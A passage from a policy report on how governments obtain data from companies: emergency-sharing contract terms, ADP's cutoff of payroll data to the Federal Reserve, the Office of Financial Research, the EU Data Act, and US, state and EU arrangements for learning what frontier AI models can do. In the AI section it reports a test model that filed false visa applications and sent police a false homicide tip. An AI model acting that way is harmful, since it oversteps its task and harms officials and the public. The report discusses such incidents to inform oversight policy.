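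| Scope | Gallons of each fuel at each station, for 30 days | Any records relevant to fuel supply |
| Definitions | An attached data dictionary; fuel that pumps cannot reach does not count | Each company's usual measures |
| Deadline | 6 a.m. every day, starting the day after the trigger | As soon as practicable |
| Validation | Inspectors may check tanks and sales records | The company certifies its own figures |
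| Onward sharing | Only to agencies that the agreement names | To anyone helping with the response |
| Price | Free in an emergency; otherwise audited cost plus 5 percent | A reasonable fee |
| Confidentiality | No figures for single stations published for a year | The state protects sensitive information |
| Notice | 90 days in writing, and no withdrawal during an emergency | Either side may leave at any time |
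| Handover | Full history, data dictionary, checking rules and 60 days of help | Reasonable cooperation with the next supplier |

A strict trigger, such as a declaration signed by the governor, protects companies from officials who call any inconvenience an emergency, and a court can easily check whether it has been met. But the declaration may come too late. Nobody would have declared a mortgage emergency in June 2005, when better records would have been most useful. One solution is to collect a few items all the time and more after a declaration, as the United States now does with hospitals.

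Companies prefer a short, fixed list of data items because they can program the reporting once, and a short list also limits what officials learn about private individuals. But agencies' needs change. In 2020, HHS had to ask hospitals about remdesivir, which nobody would have put on a list a year earlier. A law can fix the core items and let the agency add others if it explains in writing why it needs them.

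Loose definitions are harder to justify, because within weeks the confusion they cause usually outweighs the benefit of getting data sooner. They do let companies send whatever figures they have on the first day, and early in a new kind of crisis nobody may know the right categories yet. The state could therefore accept each company's own measures at first, provided the company records what it counted.

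A firm deadline lets officials plan around the figures, but companies that cannot meet it will leave items blank or guess. The OCC avoided this in 2008 by asking for "best efforts" on the first submission and setting a monthly deadline after that.

An agency with no right to check companies' numbers has to trust them, as the states had to trust thirteen servicers' totals. Companies object that inspectors take up staff time in the middle of a crisis and may see more than they need to. Checking a random sample reduces both problems. If 5 percent of stations misreport their stock, an inspector who visits 60 stations chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95).

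It makes sense to write the clauses on onward sharing and confidentiality together, because a company will hold back its fullest records if a competitor might see them. Sharing data widely gets them to people who can act on them, such as the county fire chief, but also makes leaks more likely. The U.S. Code has a useful compromise in its rules for the Office of Financial Research, the data office that Congress created after the 2008 crisis. The office may share data with a fixed group of agencies, which must protect the data at least as well as the office does and need permission from a council of regulators to pass them on.

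Confidentiality should cover the data but not the contract. When senators asked about TeleTracking's contract with HHS, the company's lawyer cited a nondisclosure agreement. Protection for the data can also expire, since a competitor might profit from last week's stock figures but is unlikely to profit from last year's.

If an agency agrees on a price in advance, it doesn't have to negotiate one when it can't do without the data. The CDC was in roughly that position in 2021, after a year of receiving mobility data for free. Free data costs the agency less, but a company that earns nothing from a service loses no income by ending it. A "reasonable fee" suits cases where neither side can yet tell how much work the request will involve.

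The notice period should be at least as long as the agency needs to find and test a replacement. Companies resist long notice periods because they may want to close a product that loses money, and some will sign only if they can leave at will. Handover matters most when a contractor runs the collection, as the OCC's did. If the contractor considers its rules for checking the data trade secrets, it can deposit them with a third party that releases them only if the contractor leaves or fails.

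### The payroll data that ADP stopped sending

The Federal Reserve lost access to ADP's payroll data in 2025. ADP runs payrolls for about 26 million US workers, roughly a fifth of the private workforce, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*. Since at least 2018, it had given the Fed anonymized payroll records, which Fed economists used to build a weekly measure of employment. Roytburg (2025) reported in *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market* that ADP charged nothing for the records.

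The records had been useful during the pandemic. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, wrote in an IMF magazine article (2025) that the weekly measure showed large job losses in late March 2020, more than a month before the official monthly report did.

On August 28, 2025, Christopher Waller, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, mentioned the measure in a speech arguing for lower interest rates. ADP stopped sending the data after the speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025). Roytburg dates the cutoff to late August, which would be within three days of the speech. But Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told ADP in a letter two months later that the exact timing was still unclear. Dayen first reported the cutoff in *The American Prospect* on October 21, and Axios' *The real trouble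 with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) confirmed it.

ADP's chief economist declined to explain why the company stopped giving data to the Fed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*. Dayen's sources said the company was unhappy about Waller's disclosure. They may be right, but Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had already described the collaboration in a public speech in 2019. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official job figures, told Roytburg that ADP might instead have found a fault in its data, or that investors might have asked why it was giving the data away. If publicity was the problem, ADP and the Fed could have avoided it by agreeing in writing on what officials could say.

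The loss came at a bad time because a government shutdown began on October 1 and halted the official employment reports. Powell asked ADP to resume sharing the data, but it had not done so when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the matter on October 22, according to MishTalk's *Flying Blind*. If ADP had been required to give 90 days' notice and had done so the day after Waller's speech, the data would have kept coming until November 27, about two weeks after the shutdown ended.

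The Federal Reserve did have other sources. The table draws on Dayen, Roytburg and CPA Practice Advisor.

| Source | What it offered | Limits in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP's public reports | Monthly job changes; weekly estimates from October 28 | Less detailed than the private records |
| State unemployment claims | Weekly counts of people filing | No seasonal adjustment; nothing on hiring |
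| Chicago Fed forecast of the unemployment rate | An update twice a month | Relied partly on a government survey that had stopped |
| Estimates from Carlyle and Revelio, two private firms | Monthly job changes | Differed widely |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Payroll counts for 95 percent of US jobs | Six months old |
| Regional bank surveys and business contacts | Early signs of change | Partial and often anecdotal |

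Private estimates for September differed on whether employment was growing. Carlyle and Revelio estimated gains of 17,000 and 60,000 jobs, while ADP estimated a loss of 32,000. Later, during the shutdown, two private sources differed by 100,000 jobs. The Richmond Fed (2026) attributed such gaps to different definitions of employment.

Private figures also depend on official ones. ADP adjusts its employment counts once a year to match the Quarterly Census. Sahm also needed official data when helping to turn card payments from First Data, a processing company, into daily estimates of retail sales. The raw totals rose whenever First Data won new clients, so the team reweighted them using a government census of businesses. A long gap in official statistics would therefore make the private substitutes less accurate.

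ADP's decision probably did limited damage. Its new weekly figures are public, and ADP (2026) was still publishing them in May. A presentation by the San Francisco Fed lists ADP among the private sources that filled the gap during the shutdown. But the public figures are four-week averages, and the Federal Reserve cannot recalculate or break them down as it could with the underlying records. Outsiders, though, can now see the same weekly figures as the central bank. Sahm had warned that policymakers are harder to hold to account when they rely on data the public cannot see.

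### What Congress and regulators built after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Office of Financial Research within the Treasury. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that officials learned during the 2008 crisis how little they knew, especially about finance outside traditional banks. The office collects and analyzes data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal and state regulators.

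Under the U.S. Code, the Office of Financial Research can require reports from any financial company to assess threats to financial stability. If the company already has a regulator, the office must first consult that regulator and, whenever possible, use data the regulator can supply. To issue a subpoena, the director must find in writing that the office needs the data and has consulted the regulator. If the company still refuses, a federal court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt.

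These powers would have helped in 2007 with the many nonprime lenders that were not banks. The duty to consult is also meant to settle in advance the kind of objection that Wells Fargo raised with the states. Standard definitions could take longer, because the statute gives regulators up to three years to adopt the office's data standards. After that, the office can apply them itself.

The Office of Financial Research's best recent work concerns repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm borrows cash by selling securities and promising to buy them back, often the next day. Regulators already had data on about $7 trillion of these loans. A new collection has added more than $5 trillion in loans made directly between two firms, without a clearinghouse, according to the office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. Regulators had no data on this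 type of loan before the collection began, more than 14 years after Congress gave the office its powers.

The office then shrank quickly. The table gives its own figures, with staff counted as full-time equivalents.

| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2027, planned |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 189 | 72 |
| Data Center staff | 29 | 10 |
| Research and Analysis Center staff | 40 | 24 |
| Spending | $100.5 million | $62.0 million |

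It has also closed a shared platform where regulators could analyze data together. Republicans in Congress tried to use a 2025 bill to abolish the office, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the bill could not include the provision, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Large financial companies pay for the office, so cutting it does not reduce the deficit.

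The charge of duplication is hard to reconcile with the repo data, which no other agency had. In *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*, Kutler (2026) also reports complaints that the office exceeded its authority in gathering data and left the data vulnerable to hackers, but adds that it never suffered a breach. In January 2026 a House Democrat introduced a bill to set minimum staffing and budget levels for the office. The office still has subpoena power by law, but it plans to have only about ten people in the center that would collect and check the data.

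The National Mortgage Database addresses the gap that the Congressional Oversight Panel complained about in 2009. The FHFA and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau jointly run and fund it, and the FHFA uses it to help meet a legal duty to survey the mortgage market every month. According to the FHFA, the database is a representative sample of 5 percent of US home mortgages. Its core records come from a credit bureau, much as the Panel had suggested, and include the borrowers' other debts. With such records, the Federal Reserve's staff might have noticed the second mortgages they missed in 2005.

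A 5 percent sample of mortgages gives more precise estimates for large areas than for small ones. Suppose 5 percent of borrowers are behind on their mortgages. In a state with 500,000 mortgages, the sample has about 25,000 loans, and the estimate will usually fall between 4.7 and 5.3 percent. In a county with 2,000 mortgages, it has about 100 loans, and the estimate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent.

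The FHFA updated the database's public statistics on June 26, 2026. Its partner, the bureau, is in a weaker position. In August, the Federal Reserve OIG (2026), which also oversees the bureau, reviewed the effects of staff and contract cuts there. The FHFA's legal duty gives it a reason to continue even if the bureau stops paying its share, but it would have to replace that funding.

Two other reforms gave data to investors and the public as well as to regulators. Since 2013, at the FHFA's direction, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published monthly payment histories for millions of the mortgages they guarantee. Their main files cover ordinary fixed-rate loans, so similar files in 2005 would not have shown the growth in interest-only lending. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring sellers of publicly registered mortgage securities to disclose up to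 270 items about each loan. The rule does not apply to private sales to large investors.

### Emergency access under the EU Data Act

Chapter V of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, lets public bodies demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need." Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* explains that this means either a public emergency or an ordinary public task that a body cannot carry out without the data. National authorities, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and other EU bodies can make requests. The table summarizes the Act's rules.

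| | Public emergency | Other public task |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The body needs the data to respond and cannot get them another way in time and on equivalent terms | The law assigns the task, the missing data prevent it, and the body has tried other means, including an offer to buy at market rates |
| Kind of data | Personal data only if other data are not enough | Nonpersonal data only |
| Small companies | Must comply | Exempt |
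| Time for the company to object | 5 working days | 30 working days |
| Payment | None, though small companies can claim their costs and a reasonable margin | Costs plus a reasonable margin, with an exception for some official statistics |

An emergency must be temporary, and the authorities must have officially declared or recognized it. Pandemics, natural disasters and major cyberattacks can qualify. A financial crisis might, but a slow build-up of risky lending would not.

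Each request under Chapter V of the EU Data Act must be proportionate and specify the data, the purpose and the deadline. The public body may not use the data for a purpose incompatible with the one in the request, and must erase them when it no longer needs them. It can ask for trade secrets only when strictly necessary, and it can't use Chapter V to investigate crimes or collect taxes. A company may refuse if it does not control the data, or if another body has already obtained them for the same purpose and has not yet erased them.

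Chapter V deals well with when authorities can request data, price and confidentiality, but it has no data dictionary and covers only data that a company already holds. An authority could use it to get bed counts from a private hospital in a pandemic, but probably could not have used it to do what the OCC did and make mortgage servicers record the terms of their loan modifications. Two hospital groups might also answer the same request with incompatible figures unless the authority had agreed on definitions with them beforehand.

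In November 2025, two months after these rules took effect, the European Commission (2025) proposed to narrow them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to the law firm activeMind.legal, the proposal would delete Articles 14 and 15, which contain the current duty and test, and make a public emergency the only ground for a request. The Commission said it wanted to give governments enough data in floods or pandemics without burdening companies at other times (announcement republished in WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*).

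Under the current rules, a national statistics office that lost a source like ADP's could demand nonpersonal payroll totals after trying to buy them. The proposal would allow such demands only in an emergency. The conditions for non-emergency demands are strict enough that few bodies may ever make one, but the option gives them some bargaining power and a way to obtain data before a crisis. Removing it would also make access depend more on how "public emergency" is defined. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, lists that term among the vague concepts that lawmakers should tighten.

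Proposals from the other EU institutions differ. A compromise text among the member states, dated May 29, 2026, would tighten the provisions on emergency requests, according to *EU Data Act overhaul narrows data requests, clarifies GDPR oversight* (Tar, 2026). In June, a draft opinion for a committee of the European Parliament (2026) proposed keeping some access outside emergencies. The changes were still proposals in July, when Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reviewed them, so the original rules remained in force.

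### Whether compulsion makes companies collect or share less

A company that expects officials to demand a record may decide not to keep it, or may stop sharing more than the law requires. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. It probably depends on whether the company needs the record for its own business.

Google's handling of location data gives the objection some support. US police had been getting court orders that required the company to identify phones near crime scenes. In December 2023 Google announced that it would store location histories on users' phones instead of its own servers, which would leave it with little to hand over. Google presented the change as a privacy improvement, and it probably was one. But location histories had also supplied the data for its COVID-19 mobility reports.

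The SEC's rule on mortgage securities is a weaker example. Sellers of private-label securities have relied almost entirely on private sales since the rule took effect, which fits the objection. But the registered market had nearly disappeared before the SEC adopted the rule, so the rule did not cause that decline, though it may have helped prevent a recovery. In September 2025 the SEC asked for comments on whether to change the requirements.

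Mortgage servicers, hospitals and payroll companies cannot easily stop keeping records that they need to collect payments, treat patients and pay wages. Requiring companies to share data can even improve their records, as the OCC's order did for servicers' records of loan modifications. Voluntary sharing does not guarantee continued access either, since ADP withdrew data that no one had compelled it to provide.

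Companies should be less reluctant to share data if governments pay their costs and limit reuse. These terms will be less effective for records that a company doesn't need, such as phone locations. If a law covers only data that companies already hold, as Chapter V does, a company can avoid requests by not keeping the records. Lawmakers could require companies to keep them, but the loss of privacy from storing everyone's movements in case of an epidemic would probably outweigh the value of the data.

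## What AI developers know and how governments get it now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, need detailed records of what their models can do because they use them to decide what to build next and when to release it. They are therefore unlikely to stop keeping these records just to avoid giving them to the government. But US officials depend mostly on developers' consent to see anything before a model's release, and most federal arrangements give officials a model to test but not the developer's own records.

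### What a developer knows

Capability information is knowledge of what a model can do, including a model that nobody outside the company has used. Developers produce most of it by testing models for skills such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. They also know how their staff use unreleased models, what has gone wrong, what they plan to train next and how much of that work AI is doing.

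| Information | What the developer may know | What outsiders can learn from a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores at each stage of training, including for versions without safeguards | Roughly what the final version can do |
| Internal use | Who uses unreleased models, and for what | Nothing |
| Safety incidents | What a model did, and how staff responded | Whether the released version can do the same thing |
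| Training plans | Timing, size and purpose of the next training runs | Almost nothing |
| AI-assisted research | How much code and how many experiments AI produces | How well the model does research tasks, but not how the company uses it |

Outside tests can easily underestimate what a model can do. Developers train released models to refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who cannot get a model to attack a network may not know whether it lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that results also depend heavily on the software tools around the model. A developer with better tools may get more out of the same model.

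Outsiders also can't tell from a released model how long the company has had it. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside the top companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

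Developers sometimes publish figures on AI-assisted research. Anthropic has reported that its output of production code per employee in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80 percent of it. These figures are informative, but eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean research is going eight times faster. Outsiders also can't compare Anthropic with its rivals unless the rivals count in the same way.

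People affected by an AI incident may not notice it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model in testing filled in the State Department's public visa form once in May and 19 times in August. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department about the visa forms on October 8. The department had not processed any of the applications, and it apparently did not know that a model had sent them until Anthropic told it.

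By then the first application was more than four months old. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic noticed, so a strict reporting deadline would have saved at most about two weeks. Closer monitoring of the model during testing could have saved months.

### The arrangements in December 2026

The table lists the main arrangements and the route each one uses.

| Arrangement | Route | What officials get | Status |
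|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office | Asking | Models to test before and after release | In use since 2024 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Asking | Some models for up to 30 days | Framework finished in August, unpublished |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Requiring | Withdrawal of the models, but no information | Imposed and lifted in June |
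| White House accord | Asking | Audits that the companies commission | Auditors due by December 31 |
| White House statement on incidents | Requiring, with no stated penalty | Immediate notice of incidents | Issued October 9 |
| California law | Requiring | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York law | Requiring | Incident reports | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
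| EU AI Act | Requiring | Incident reports, documents and models to test | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Companies' own publications | Using what companies release | Whatever the company includes | Irregular |

Governments get little information from AI developers by buying it. An agency can pay to use a model like any other customer, but this doesn't give it the developer's records, and it usually gets the model no earlier than other customers do.

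### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The three newer agreements followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

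Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. This gives it a major advantage over outside testers, because its staff can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part.

The agreements cover only the developers that sign them. Meta was not one of the five developers with announced agreements in May, though it later joined the White House accord. The America First Policy Institute adds that the government has no insight into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which an OpenAI co-founder started and which has never released a model.

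The public learns little from federal tests of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Hospitals, banks and state governments that rely on these models therefore can't see what the federal testers found.

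### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after the former White House AI czar David Sacks raised concerns.

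The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government must protect the developers' secrets and cannot use these provisions to create a mandatory license.

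The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer releases a model to partners on May 1 and to the public on June 1, officials could start testing it on April 1, two months before the public gets it.

The order's test covers only cyber capabilities. If a new model were much better than its predecessor at designing a dangerous virus but no better at hacking, that improvement would not make it qualify, though CAISI could still test the model under its own agreement.

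The government may find it difficult to use the 30 days well. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. If all five developers with CAISI agreements released models at that pace and each review took the full 30 days, about three models would be under review at any time (5 × 30/49 ≈ 3.1). That would mean about 37 reviews a year, close to the total number of evaluations CAISI had completed by May. Some releases would fall below the threshold, and minor updates would need less work, but several agencies would still have to keep trained staff ready all year. The order provided no new money for this.

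The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, an official confirmed that it was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Five weeks later, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

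It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, because publishing them would show attackers which skills the government worries about and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts this but argues that officials could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. For decades, export rules on encryption stated the key lengths they covered, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. De Mooy also wants officials to report each year how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, and Congress cannot tell whether the system works without them.

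### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after signing an order with no mandatory rules, the administration used older powers to make Anthropic restrict two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a version with weaker hacking and biology skills, three days earlier. The company cut off every customer because it could not easily comply any other way.

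Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Commerce let selected partners back in on June 26, citing progress on safeguards, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. The shutdown ended on July 1, after 19 days.

Lutnick's order required Anthropic to withdraw the models but not to report anything about them, so it did not directly give officials more information. But it probably made other developers more willing to cooperate. When OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, it agreed to the government's request to limit access at first, and the limits lasted two weeks. De Mooy suspects developers had calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

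Because of this pressure, companies are less free to refuse a "voluntary" request, and officials have less reason to fear that they will. But the pressure is still a poor substitute for a legal duty to report. Export controls restrict who can use a model, and officials can impose them only if they already know enough to be alarmed. The controls also hurt innocent customers. A hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight, and could not have foreseen this from any published rule.

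### The White House accord and the demand for incident reports

On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The commitments include internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

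The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor working inside a company could see records that outside testers cannot, such as logs of internal use. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and officials will learn little if the findings go only to its board.

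The task force behind the accord took a harder line after Anthropic disclosed its incidents, announcing on October 9 that AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional." Curi and colleagues point out that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. De Mooy had explained in August that even an executive order cannot create new penalties unless a law already authorizes them, and a task force has no more authority than an executive order.

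The statement also leaves "incident" undefined. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether to report a model that tried to send a false tip but failed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warns that settling on a definition can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies had to report.

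### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), it requires large AI companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks. The act applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

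Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. No federal arrangement requires this regularly. But the summaries cover only what the developers have assessed, and the state has no equivalent of CAISI to check them.

The act's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Twenty false visa applications would probably not have counted.

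New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, starting January 1, 2027. California usually allows 15 days.

The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models and appoint independent experts to test them.

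RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified US threshold, but reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the office is a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term, so a developer could offer an evaluator the public version of a model and argue that it had complied. The duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, and it is less clear how far they cover a model that only a company's staff use.

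### Models that only staff can use

The America First Policy Institute argues that Executive Order 14409 has a loophole, because the government's 30 days of access are counted back from the date a developer plans to release a model to others. If a developer finished training a model on March 1, let its staff use it immediately and planned to give it to partners on April 30, the government's access could start on March 31. Staff would already have used the model for a month, perhaps to help build the next one. If the developer never planned to release the model, the 30 days would never start.

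The order does let developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered. The institute finds it unclear whether that would involve any testing. The June export controls had a similar gap, because the letter to Anthropic named two models but not their successors. Another model in the Mythos line reportedly finished training in late June with no controls on it. If so, foreign employees who were barred from Mythos 5 might have been able to use a stronger model.

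CAISI has tested unreleased models, and California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, so the institute overstates its case when it describes these models as "entirely unknown" to the government. But CAISI tests only the models that developers offer, so a developer could keep a model to itself by not offering it. A developer's staff may also be using a more capable model to build the next generation of models, which is the work officials most need to follow.

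The institute proposes three fixes. The government could interpret the existing framework as covering internal models, require top companies to give agencies access to those models, or have the companies report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best ones. The reports could include test scores, the amount of computing power used internally and known security weaknesses.

Under the first two options, a developer would have to disclose any model as soon as it matched or beat the company's best score on the classified test. This would be hard to apply during training, when a model may set a new record every few days, and someone would have to run the classified test inside the company each time. Monthly reports would avoid most of these problems and cost less, but officials would have to trust the figures unless they could test some of the models themselves.

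### Washington first, then London

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading developers' models before release since the government set it up in 2023. The developers, mostly American, take part voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems first and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

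The White House then reversed the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed the reversal when the story appeared. Two days later, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the framework's open questions.

If the US and Britain tested a model at the same time, both governments would have longer to prepare, and two teams would probably find more problems than one. If US agencies went first and used all 30 days, and the developer then gave the model to its partners, British testers could start no earlier than private companies. The argument for testing in Washington first is that a model that can find security holes in US government systems is dangerous to show to anyone else until the government has fixed them, but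 Britain also needs time to fix its own systems.

Britain would be in a weak position if the request were made again. Its institute relies on developers' goodwill, and a developer that has just seen the Commerce Department shut down two models is unlikely to defy the US government to help Britain. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to demand access, but it too would be asking companies to choose between the EU and the US.

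### Proposals for new rules

Bills in Congress would replace some of these voluntary arrangements with legal requirements. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill from June, would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department, which would have to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which House members drafted in July, is broader. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

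The FRONTIER Act would require transparency and incident reports from any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill also provides for independent audits and an emergency power, and would override state laws in three areas. If California's reports on internal use fell in one of these areas, officials would know less than before unless federal reports replaced them.

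A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply because developers know before training whether they will cross it. De Mooy calls it a screen, not a measure of danger. A developer can keep a training run just under the limit, more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and further training afterwards can add new skills with little extra computing. A capability test avoids these problems, but nobody knows the result until the model exists. A law could use computing power to decide who must report and a capability test to decide which models officials examine first.

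Another dispute is over what should happen if the government doesn't finish a review in time. De Mooy wants a fixed limit on reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests with a similar deadline and no power to block a release. It warned that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Both are right, but a review with no deadline would let an understaffed agency hold up a model indefinitely. Requiring the agency to publish how many reviews it failed to finish would be a better safeguard, and would also give Congress a reason to fund it.

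In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials do not regularly ask for this information under any of the federal arrangements. If AI is speeding up research, the gap between the models a company has and those officials last tested could widen quickly, and figures on internal research would be one of the few early signs.

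Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a more demanding plan in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The largest developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could stop a dangerous training run. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This wait would directly address internal use, but it could slow developers a good deal because it is longer than the 49 days between a leading developer's releases.

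Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to control, often by burdening smaller competitors. If hosting evaluators and meeting the other requirements cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent. A large developer might gladly pay that much to hold back a rival. It may also have more influence over the officials who decide which training runs to stop.

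The objection is weaker for reporting. Developers already know their test scores, their incidents and how much computing power their staff use, so sending these to an agency each month would cost little, and Congress could exempt companies below a certain size. Amodei also has an obvious reason to want predictable rules after what happened to Anthropic in June. Self-interest is a good reason to examine the plan's thresholds and costs closely, but it isn't evidence that officials could get the same information without a legal duty.

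## Which lessons carry over to AI, and what a request would contain

The OCC got comparable records on 23 million mortgages within a few months because it could order nine banks to report in the same terms. The case for asking AI developers for data in the same way rests on six premises:

1. A few companies hold most of the facts that officials need.
2. Each company measures those facts in its own way, so officials cannot compare the figures until everyone uses the same definitions.
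3. Data that officials first request after trouble starts arrive too late for the early decisions.
4. The facts exist as records that a company can hand over.
5. Officials cannot learn enough by running their own tests.
6. Reporting does more good than harm, even if it exposes some secrets or makes some companies test less.

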